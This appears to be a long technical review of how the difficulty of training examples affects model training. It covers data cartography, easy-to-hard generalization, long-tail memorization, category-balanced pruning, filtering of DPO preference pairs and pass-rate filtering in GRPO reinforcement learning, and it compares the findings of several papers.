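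Many of the hardest examples had wrong labels. In one WinoGrande item, Jason got into financial trouble and Joel did not, because one of them managed money poorly, and the labeled answer is Joel. To find such errors, the researchers reversed some labels, retrained the model and fitted a simple classifier to recognize the reversed labels from confidence alone. They applied it to the original data and checked samples by hand. On WinoGrande, 67% of the examples it flagged were mislabeled or too ambiguous to answer, compared with 13% of those it did not flag. On SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

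These percentages describe only the flagged examples, which were 31 of about 40,000 in WinoGrande and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI. Even if all the flagged SNLI examples were in the hard-to-learn third, they would be only about 9% of it. This may explain why the hard-to-learn examples were still good training data despite their known errors.

AFLite, an algorithm by Le Bras and colleagues, is designed to remove the easy part of a dataset. It ranks examples by how often simple linear classifiers predict their labels correctly and removes the most predictable, because their labels may depend on a superficial clue, such as a word that often appears with one answer. When Swayamdipta and colleagues used AFLite to select a third of WinoGrande for training, accuracy was 86.6% on the new questions and 76.8% on held-out WinoGrande questions. This was better than training on a random third (85.6%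 and 73.3%) but worse than training on the ambiguous third, which was selected by variability (87.6% and 78.7%).

### Learning from easy questions alone

If a model could learn everything it needs from easy questions, filtering out the hard ones would cost little. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that this was often nearly true. They tested models on hard questions after giving them either easy or hard examples, and measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

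(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none).

If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without any examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gain from the hard ones.

The researchers used four sets of questions, on school science, high-school and college science and maths, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflected difficulty for people, including school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps, and the seventh was based on a model's loss. With Llama 2, an open language model, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain. Some of these experiments put eight or ten examples in the prompt, and others used 160 examples to train a small part of the model or a simple classifier on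 top of it.

Training on easy examples could even be better if hard ones cost more to label or had more labeling errors. When the researchers assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to label, spending the same budget on easy ones usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. When they assumed that hard examples are mislabeled twice as often, training on easy ones worked better once at least 10% of the easy labels were wrong. They consider such error rates plausible, since even experts can get up to 40% of some specialized physics problems wrong.

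Larger gaps in difficulty reduced the benefit. For college-level questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples mostly bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. Examples with the right format but trivial content gave different results, so the models weren't learning only the format. The researchers could not rule out that some test questions had appeared in the pretraining data.

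This is strong evidence that a developer can drop hard questions when the model already knows how to answer them. It is weaker evidence for dropping questions whose labels supply something the model doesn't know, such as what people prefer when two values conflict. A few easy examples may be enough to make a model use its knowledge of chemistry, but they can't reveal a preference that only shows up in hard cases.

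### Easy for people and easy for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less favorable conclusion with a different definition of difficulty. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six public tests and fitted a formula from educational testing,

P(correct) = σ(a − b),

where a is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it. The researchers sorted each test into ten equal groups by b, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

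Training on one difficulty group helped most on groups of similar difficulty. Whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions, the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at large gaps the trained model sometimes did worse than the original. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. Results were broadly similar across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, although on arithmetic word problems the benefit carried over to other difficulty levels fairly well for the Qwen models and hardly at all for the Llama models.

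Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues comes from different definitions of "easy". Kordi and colleagues found that questions at any one level of human difficulty were spread almost evenly across their ten groups. Difficulty for models correlated with the number of reasoning steps at 0.49 on one set of maths problems but at −0.08 on another. A set of questions that are easy for people can therefore include many that are hard for models, and training on it may cover nearly the whole range of difficulty for the model.

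| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Mostly for people | For thousands of language models |
| Comparison | Easy and hard parts | Ten groups, each tested against the others |
| Training | Examples in the prompt, a simple classifier or light fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning on one group |
| Finding | Easy examples recover most of the gain | Gains fade as the gap in difficulty grows |

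This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with their model-based measure. The training also differed. Kordi and colleagues updated all of a model's weights in five passes over as few as 76 questions, which can damage abilities it already had. Their models had also already been trained to follow instructions, so there may have been little left to gain. On the school science questions, which Hase and colleagues also used, training on any difficulty group made almost no difference.

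*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) supports the idea that the training method matters. The researchers trained Qwen models on simpler versions of a task and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi's group used, improved performance on the complex versions. Reinforcement learning worked best. Kordi and colleagues also cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which reward models trained on easy data handled harder problems even when fine-tuned language models did not.

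Other recent results differ on whether hard examples help. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compares training sets of the same size but with different shares of hard examples, for a translation system that has to use prescribed technical terms. The system used the terms correctly 78.7% of the time after training on only easy examples and 89.9% after training on only hard ones. Making a quarter of the examples hard was enough to achieve 71% of this improvement. The gain was largest for Russian, which the terminology training data did not include. All the examples had passed the same quality checks, so the comparison shows what difficulty adds when the labels are good.

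*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that handles images and text. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of its fine-tuning data, but leaving them out improved accuracy on new kinds of input. Hard examples also produced larger changes to the model's weights at each step, so a few of them could strongly affect what it learned. That influence is useful if the hard examples teach something general and harmful if they are noisy or too difficult for the model.

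The learner's ability matters too. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model trained on only the three easiest of five levels of maths problems did better on the fourth level than one trained on all five. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained a model on feedback from a stronger teacher model. Very easy and very hard problems were both useful, but neither generally worked as well as a varied mixture. Kordi and colleagues also recommend covering a range of difficulties, but they trained on only one difficulty group at a time, so they didn't test a mixture.

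### Rare groups

A hard example may be the only one of its kind in the dataset. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why deleting such examples can be harmful. Feldman treats each category as a mixture of many subgroups, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few subgroups are common, but the *long tail* of rare ones makes up a large part of the data. Many subgroups will appear exactly once in a dataset.

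A learner *memorizes* an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on that example but probably would not have done so otherwise. Suppose a training set of n examples contains only one from a particular subgroup. If the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases, memorizing that example's label can improve predictions for the whole subgroup and reduce the overall error rate by around 1/n. If the subgroup is far rarer, memorizing the label brings almost no benefit. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds of subgroup when it has only one example of each, so it has to memorize both to get the benefit from the first.

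Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one from their subgroup. A learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible. With ten equally common categories, the lowest possible rate is about 15%, so failing to fit these examples raises the error rate by nearly half.

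The argument also supports memorizing some wrong labels. If an example is the only one from its subgroup and its label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the learner should memorize it, even though some such labels will be wrong. If the subgroup has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them. In a trap, however, any single label is probably wrong, so the argument doesn't support memorizing it.

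*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that memorization can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that the benefit can extend beyond the subgroup, because a model may combine features memorized from different rare examples.

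Average accuracy can hide the loss of rare or difficult groups. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compares pruning methods by their accuracy on the worst category as well as on average. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images for which the network's confidence in the label varies most during training, much like Swayamdipta's selection of ambiguous text. With one type of network on CIFAR-100, it had arguably the best average accuracy but did very badly on the worst categories. When it kept 10% of the images, it deleted some categories entirely. It tended to remove more images from categories that were already difficult for the network.

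Other methods did less harm, and mild pruning can help. Vysogorets and colleagues cite a study by Pote and colleagues in which weak categories improved after EL2N pruning removed 10% to 20% of the data. Sorscher and colleagues found that every method they tested on ImageNet made the categories more unequal in size, which lowered accuracy. After partly balancing the categories to correct for this, they found no large differences in how pruning affected the different categories.

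Vysogorets and colleagues propose setting a quota for each category. They train a model on all the data, measure its accuracy on each category using held-out examples, and keep a share of each category proportional to its error rate. If the model is right on 90% of one category and 60% of another, they keep four times as large a share of the second. Within each category they delete examples at random. After they removed half of CIFAR-100 this way, accuracy on the worst category rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points.

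A simple case shows the reason for deleting at random. Suppose two equally large categories lie along a line, and the second is twice as spread out as the first. The boundary with the lowest total error misclassifies 4.8% of the compact category and 12.1% of the spread-out one. Randomly removing half of the compact category moves this boundary so that both error rates are 9.1%. Deleting the most typical examples of each category also removes more of the compact one, but most of the deleted examples lie away from the boundary, so it hardly moves.

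The quotas also worked on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Models trained on it often classify birds by their background and get the exceptions wrong. Setting quotas for each combination of bird and background greatly improved accuracy on the combination where it was lowest, about as much as more complex methods that used all the data.

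For feedback data, quotas like these would protect difficult kinds of question only if the held-out labels were reliable. Like RHO-LOSS, the method would fail if the same trap misled most labelers in both the training and held-out data. The model would agree with most of the held-out labels on questions containing the trap, so those questions would seem easy and get a small quota.

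## Hard preference pairs in the tuning of chat models

Most of the pruning experiments used largely correct labels. Preference pairs for chat models have less reliable labels, and researchers disagree about which pairs to prune. Some have trained better models by dropping the hardest pairs, and others by training almost entirely on them.

### How direct preference optimization works

Most of this research uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Training starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the reference model, stays fixed while training changes the other. DPO treats the change in an answer's probability as a score. The *implicit reward* of an answer is

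b ln(p/p_ref),

where p is the answer's probability under the model in training, p_ref is its probability under the reference model and b is a constant. An answer has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more likely. Most papers call the constant β, but it isn't the rationality parameter. A smaller b lets the model move further from the reference model, because the same difference in reward then takes a larger change in probability.

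Let g be the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO puts this gap into the logistic choice model, which gives each pair a loss of

−ln σ(g).

Suppose b is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved the probability of the rejected one. Then g is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. The strength of the label's effect on the gap is σ(−g), as in a reward model with a rationality parameter of 1. A label that contradicts what the model has learned therefore has a much stronger effect than one that agrees with it.

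### Measures of difficulty

Researchers call a pair hard for several different reasons, and only some of them depend on the label.

| Measure | A pair is hard if | Depends on the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned step | The model takes many training steps to rank the chosen answer clearly higher | Yes |
| Validation loss | A model trained on other pairs gives the label a low probability | Yes |
| Signed implicit gap | A tuned model gives the chosen answer an implicit reward that is barely higher, or lower | Yes |
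| Absolute implicit gap | A tuned model gives both answers similar implicit rewards | No |
| Absolute external gap | A separate reward model gives both answers similar scores | No |
| Prompt difficulty | The model's own answers to the prompt get low scores on average | No |

Swapping the label on a pair changes the signed implicit gap but not the absolute gap. If the signed gap was 3, it becomes −3, and the loss rises from 0.05 to 3.05.

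Validation loss and the signed implicit gap rank pairs in the same order if the same model computes both, because −ln σ(g) always falls as g rises. Filters that use either one are loss-based. Filters that use the last three measures are situation-based, although labels can still affect them indirectly if the reward model or the tuned model was trained on the same dataset.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

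Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that very hard pairs harm a model because they exceed its capacity. They first checked that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They tuned four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, on different subsets of the data. In each run, they recorded the learned step of each of 300 held-out pairs, meaning the step after which g stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run.

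Computing the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so the researchers switched to validation loss. They split the dataset in half at random, tuned a model on each half and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. For each of the four models, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the ranking by learned step.

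Gao and colleagues then tuned four models on two datasets, UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs and is known to include wrong labels, and a smaller dataset of higher quality. Models trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs did better than models trained on all of them. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from the filtering, not the order. Hard pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, as one would expect if wrong labels were part of the cause.

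Selective DPO keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest validation loss. The researchers tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training | Mistral-7B, win rate | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, win rate | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled |
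|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO with suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The win rate rose by 16 points for Mistral and nearly 10 for Llama, which Gao and colleagues report as a gain of 9–16%. The length-controlled gains were smaller (12 and 7 points), and the researchers acknowledge that their method favors longer answers. They also took the figures for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper and chose to keep 50% after seeing results on the same 805 questions with a different judge. Both choices could exaggerate the gain, but the comparisons that used one training recipe throughout also showed a gain.

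The filter also lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. The model scored 40.7% before preference tuning, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues give two reasons. Many of the hard pairs they removed involved maths, and the tuned model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test's scoring program rejected. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The drop was much smaller for the other three models.

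### Are the hardest pairs mislabeled?

Gao and colleagues conclude that label noise is not the main cause of the harm. They sorted the smaller dataset by validation loss and flipped the labels on the hardest 40%, which should have removed the harm if wrong labels caused it. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.

This test can detect only very high error rates. If 30% of those labels were wrong, flipping all of them would make 70% wrong. The flipped labels in the table above are better evidence, because a reward model chose which labels to flip. Flipping them raised the win rate by less than a point, but the reward model may have missed errors or flipped correct labels.

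The published examples suggest that the hard pairs include both mislabeled pairs and correctly labeled pairs with difficult tasks. The three easiest pairs set a plain answer against a rejected one full of giggles and "ooh ooh". Around the point where performance begins to fall, the labels are correct but the tasks are harder, such as adding two long numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues judge two of the three hardest pairs to be mislabeled. In one, the prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a text, and the label prefers an excited ramble about passports to the answer "Yes". The model had learned from other pairs to avoid that style, so this pair got a high loss and the filter was right to remove it.

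The researchers' main evidence about capacity comes from Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard and found what share of the data, starting with the easiest, gave each model its best performance. The share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. These figures come from curves fitted to ten runs per model on a single small dataset. But wrong labels alone don't obviously explain the trend, since there is no clear reason they would help a larger model more than a small one. The trend suggests that a larger model can learn from some of the pairs that should be left out when training a small one.

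The ranking also depends on the model. Gao and colleagues got slightly worse results when they tuned a 7-billion-parameter model using difficulty scores from a 3-billion-parameter model than when they used the larger model's own scores.

### Pairs with a large gap in quality

A second group of studies measures difficulty by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping pairs with large gaps. If labelers prefer one answer 60% of the time, the ideal training target is 60%, but a single label sets it to 100%. The error is much smaller if they prefer it 95% of the time.

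This reasoning assumes that the recorded winner is truly the better answer in every pair. About 40% of the labels on such close pairs would favor the other answer, and over many similar pairs these labels would largely cancel out the exaggeration. Lin and colleagues also found direct evidence that pairs with small gaps tend to have unreliable labels. They sampled 512 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, had GPT-4 judge each one 12 times, and sorted the pairs by external gap. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Reward models trained on pairs with large gaps also led to better chat models.

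*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also selects pairs with large margins. It combines external and implicit rewards into one estimate of how likely people are to prefer the chosen answer. The aim is to protect DPO from noise in the labels and in any single reward model.

In these studies, a reward model's mistakes can make an easy pair look hard. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, avoid this problem by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. They compare easy and hard pairs in training reward models, in DPO and in reinforcement learning with GRPO. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially for smaller models, and the advantage remained when they added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

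This is the cleanest evidence in favor of easy pairs, because it uses the same measure across three kinds of training. It also fits the formula for Fisher information, in which a label's value grows with the square of the difference between the answers. But a small gap in oracle scores identifies only close calls, so a filter based on the gap would keep a trap whose two answers differ greatly in value.

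### Prompts that the model answers badly

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the difficulty of prompts instead of pairs. In self-play, the model writes five answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best answer over the worst. To measure difficulty, the researchers had the model write ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and called a prompt hard if their average score was low.

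These averages may not be comparable across prompts, because a reward model learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The measure still worked reasonably well. When the researchers sorted a sample of prompts into four levels of difficulty, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the sorting in over 85% of cases.

Training Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the hardest quarter of prompts raised its length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 24.2%. Training it on the same number of easier prompts from the other three quarters raised the rate to 29.5%, and adding the hard prompts to the easier ones slightly lowered performance. Keeping only the easiest 30% of the dataset gave a win rate of 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full dataset and 33.5% for a random 30%. The same filter helped Mistral-7B, and both models improved on a second benchmark.

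Xiao and colleagues tried to make the hard prompts more useful by choosing the best of 20 answers instead of five, and by taking the chosen answers from Llama-3-70B, a much stronger model. Neither helped, and in one version the stronger model's answers lowered the win rate to 26.1%. The researchers conclude that the limit is the model's capacity rather than the quality of the chosen answers. Another possibility is that DPO learns the recognizable style of a different model's answers instead of what makes them better.

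The disadvantage of hard prompts almost disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 34.3% after training on the hardest quarter and 34.8% after training on easier prompts. This model is the same size as Tulu 3 but was already better at following instructions, so capacity in this sense depends on a model's earlier training as well as its size.

### Keeping the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. They use a preference-tuned model to compute the signed implicit gap for every pair, then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

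They compared this selection with the full dataset and with four other selections, including a random tenth and their version of Selective DPO. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models on a standard test and the length-controlled win rates of models tuned with DPO.

| Dataset | Reward model: smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO: smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
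| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps always gave better results than training on a random tenth of the data. It also beat the other selections of the same size in every DPO comparison and in three of the four reward-model comparisons. It clearly beat training on the full dataset only in DPO on Skywork and RLHFlow. On SHP, a large set of human preferences, accuracy peaked at 71.1% with 15% of the pairs, compared with 62.8% at 5% and 69.9% at 50%. Many of these differences are only about a point, so some could be due to chance.

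Qi and colleagues justify the method by the size of the update, which is scaled by σ(−g). If all gaps are zero or more, this factor is largest when the gap is zero, where the model is also most uncertain about the winner. But the factor keeps growing as the gap falls below zero, where the model used for selection ranks the rejected answer higher. They call these reversed pairs undesirable, yet they rank by the signed gap, so the most strongly reversed pairs come first. If that model contradicts more than 10% of the labels, every pair in the selected tenth is reversed. Ranking by the absolute gap would have selected the pairs on which the model was undecided, which is closer to what their argument supports.

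### Why the results conflict

The clearest conflict is between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues. Validation loss and the signed implicit gap measure nearly the same thing, yet one group discards the end of the ranking that the other keeps. The external gap is a different measure. Gao and colleagues found that its distribution overlapped heavily between pairs with low and high validation loss, so evidence that pairs with a large external gap are better doesn't settle the dispute.

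Part of the answer may be which model ranks the pairs. Selective DPO ranks them with copies of the same model, freshly tuned on half of the dataset. A high loss can then mean that the pair is too difficult for that model or that its label is wrong. Qi and colleagues used a model that had already had several rounds of preference tuning on other data. It may handle most pairs correctly, so that the ones it ranks as hard are those a weaker model can learn from. They got similar results with two other tuned models, but they did not try one tuned only on the dataset they were filtering.

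The baselines differ too. Gao and colleagues compared training on the easier half of the dataset with training on all of it, while the strongest results for pairs with the smallest gaps come from comparisons with a random tenth of the data. Both findings could be true. Dropping the worst pairs might improve a large dataset, but when only a few pairs can be used, the best ones might be those the model hasn't yet learned.

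Qi and colleagues included Selective DPO as a baseline, and DPO training on the pairs it selected never gave a higher length-controlled win rate than training on a random 10% of the pairs. But they had it keep only 10% of the pairs instead of 50%, and Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping too few easy pairs gives poor results. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as selecting pairs with a large margin and low uncertainty in the reward model, whereas the original uses only the average validation loss.

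Xiao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues reached different conclusions about difficulty even though both tuned Tulu 3 using UltraFeedback prompts, so the model being trained can't fully explain the conflict. The amount of data, which determined whether easy or hard examples were better in the pruning theory, doesn't explain it either, since studies on both sides used UltraFeedback. However, the two groups trained on different kinds of pairs. In self-play, each pair consists of the best and worst of five answers, so even an easy prompt yields a pair with a large gap in reward model scores.

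The evidence for dropping the hardest pairs is stronger overall for small models and ordinary chat. It covers several measures and includes the oracle experiment. The results for the smallest gaps show that a high loss under one model doesn't make a pair useless for another.

### Combining the two gaps

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, try to reconcile two rules that other researchers had found to work, keeping pairs with large external gaps and keeping pairs with small implicit gaps. Their measure, *alignment potential*, is

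|external gap| − |implicit gap|.

It is high when the reward model scores one answer clearly higher than the other and the language model hasn't yet learned that difference. The first three pairs below are invented, and the fourth comes from their data.

| Pair | External gap | Implicit gap | Keep large external gaps? | Keep small implicit gaps? | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference, already learned | 5 | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
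| Close call | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Clear difference, not yet learned | 5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
| Models disagree | 6.2 | −5.5 | Yes | No | 0.7 |

In the fourth pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer higher, while the language model preferred the correct one. Subtracting the signed gaps would give 11.7, one of the highest scores in the dataset. Subtracting their absolute values gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the highest-scoring tenth of pairs under each version, and it agreed with the labels notably more often for the pairs chosen using absolute values.

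Models tuned on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential had higher length-controlled win rates than models tuned on a random 40%, by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. They also beat models tuned on pairs chosen by either gap alone. The researchers computed the implicit gap before any preference tuning, when DPO's implicit rewards are all zero, so they used an answer's average log-probability per token instead. Their "small implicit gap" therefore differs from the one Qi and colleagues use.

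The absolute values protect against a bad label only when the language model is right. If the label is sound but the language model has learned a bias against it, the two gaps again have opposite signs and the pair scores close to zero. Alignment potential does not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement, so it can discard a pair that would correct the model.

### What a loss filter removes in a trap

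When most raters choose a tempting but wrong answer, as in the Linda problem, a loss filter removes the correct labels first. Suppose three of four raters choose the tempting answer. A model that learns those odds gives each of the three biased labels a loss of −ln 0.75, or 0.29, and the correct label a loss of −ln 0.25, or 1.39. Removing the quarter of the labels with the highest loss therefore leaves only labels that favor the tempting answer.

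The damage can be hard to see in a mixed dataset. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are ordinary questions that raters label correctly 90% of the time, and the other 100 are traps like this one. A model that has learned both patterns would have the following losses.

| Labels | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, ordinary question | 90 | 2.30 |
| Sound, trap | 25 | 1.39 |
| Biased, trap | 75 | 0.29 |
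| Correct, ordinary question | 810 | 0.11 |

Removing the 115 labels with the highest loss raises the share of correct labels in the whole dataset from 83.5% to 91.5%, but lowers it from 25% to zero on the traps. The filter would probably still look like a success on a benchmark of ordinary questions.

A stricter filter does better here. Removing half of the labels, as Selective DPO does, removes all the trap labels and leaves only correct ones. But this works only because the model's predictions are less confident on the traps than on ordinary questions. If 95% of raters fall for the trap, each biased label has a loss of 0.05, the lowest in the dataset, so the filter keeps all 95 biased labels along with 405 correct ones. The biased labels' share of the data doubles to 19%, and the dataset is no more accurate overall than before.

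Selecting the labels with the highest loss keeps the correct trap labels but mixes them with many more ordinary mistakes. In the table, the 115 hardest labels consist of 25 correct trap labels and 90 errors.

These calculations assume that the model learns the trap as a general pattern, such as a preference for fluent answers with hidden errors. Validation loss comes from pairs the model did not train on, so the model would favor neither answer if the trap were unlike any other. Both labels would then have a loss of about 0.69, and the filter couldn't separate them. Selective DPO is vulnerable to raters' errors that follow a general pattern, because it computes losses with models tuned on the same raters' labels.

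This is a derivation, and no study appears to have measured how many sound labels a loss filter removes from traps. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence, comparing the human labels in Anthropic's preference dataset with the scores of eight leading reward models. 7% of the labels conflicted with all eight models, and another 19% conflicted with five to seven of them. Three annotators then judged 40 pairs from each level of agreement and explained their decisions.

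The researchers sorted the pairs where all eight reward models and most of the annotators rejected the original label by the cause of the disagreement. They classed 64% as mislabeled. In 18%, people had different tastes or standards, as in the split votes on chatbot answers, and in another 18% both answers were harmful, wrong or irrelevant. A filter that deletes every label the reward models reject would therefore remove mostly mistakes, but also many labels that were not mistakes. The 64% also excludes pairs where the annotators sided with the original label against all eight models, and correct labels on pairs that mislead the models would most likely be found there.

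Based on these findings, Yeh and colleagues flipped the labels that all eight models rejected, deleted pairs about harmlessness that most of the models rejected, and kept the rest. GPT-4o judged a model tuned on the result to be as good as or better than one tuned on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. Flipping is riskier than deletion when a question has a tempting wrong answer, because it turns a correct label into another label favoring that answer. To measure that risk, researchers would need to add questions with known answers to an ordinary preference dataset, have people label them, and count the labels that the filter removes or flips.

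## Reinforcement learning on problems the model usually fails

Maths and programming problems avoid much of the trouble with unreliable labels because a program can compare an answer with an answer key or run code against tests, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass. A hard problem is one that the model usually fails. Developers can filter the situations, by dropping problems with low pass rates, or filter the model's choices, by keeping those problems and dropping the failed attempts.

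### What a group of attempts teaches

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each problem, it takes four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
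4. The update makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the change per update, and usually a penalty for moving away from a reference model, keep training stable.

If one of eight attempts is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The advantage is 2.65 for the right attempt and −0.38 for each wrong one. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

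For a problem with pass rate p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The table shows what this means for groups of eight.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average number of attempts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 104 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

A rare success has a large effect when it occurs. In a group of eight attempts, a single success has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success when the group splits evenly. But the absolute advantages across the group add up to 5.3 with one success and 8 with four, so an even split still moves the model most. This is similar to the finding that close calls can be the most informative.

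Some developers deliberately give hard problems more weight. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra. Its developers compute advantages by dividing by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. A single success in eight attempts then has an advantage of 7, while each of four successes in eight still has an advantage of 1.

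### Filtering before and during training

A common filter keeps problems whose pass rate falls within a fixed range, such as the 20% to 80% that Lambert describes. To train a model to analyze data, *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first samples eight attempts at each problem and keeps problems with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8, which means one to six successes. *Act Wisely* (2026) keeps any problem with at least one success and one failure in eight attempts.

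Developers disagree more about the lower limit on pass rates than the upper one. *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples problems evenly across pass rates from 0% to 80%, including problems the model never solved. Washbourne and colleagues set an upper limit of 75% for their first stage of reinforcement learning and chose mostly problems with much lower pass rates.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, filters during training instead. It samples attempts at more problems than it needs and drops the groups in which every attempt got the same reward. Those groups would have had zero advantages, so dropping them loses no information about which attempts were better. The problems also stay in the dataset, so one that the model fails eight times now can come up again after the model has improved, whereas a filter applied before training would remove it permanently.

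The drawback is that this approach generates attempts only to discard them. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) avoids this by filtering problems before training, then filters the remaining problems again using later versions of the model. In one stage, Washbourne and colleagues instead adjust the difficulty of the problems, which come from 400 puzzle generators. They start each generator at the level where the model solves half the puzzles, then raise the level when the model solves more than 70% of a group and lower it when the model solves none.

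*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed filter with GRESO, a method that uses each problem's record during training to predict whether it is still useful. With the same number of attempts, the fixed filter scored 1 to 9 points lower on average across six maths tests, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the fixed filter scored 51.6% and GRESO 58.6%, each with 6.3 million attempts. DAPO's method scored 57.8% with 13.1 million attempts.

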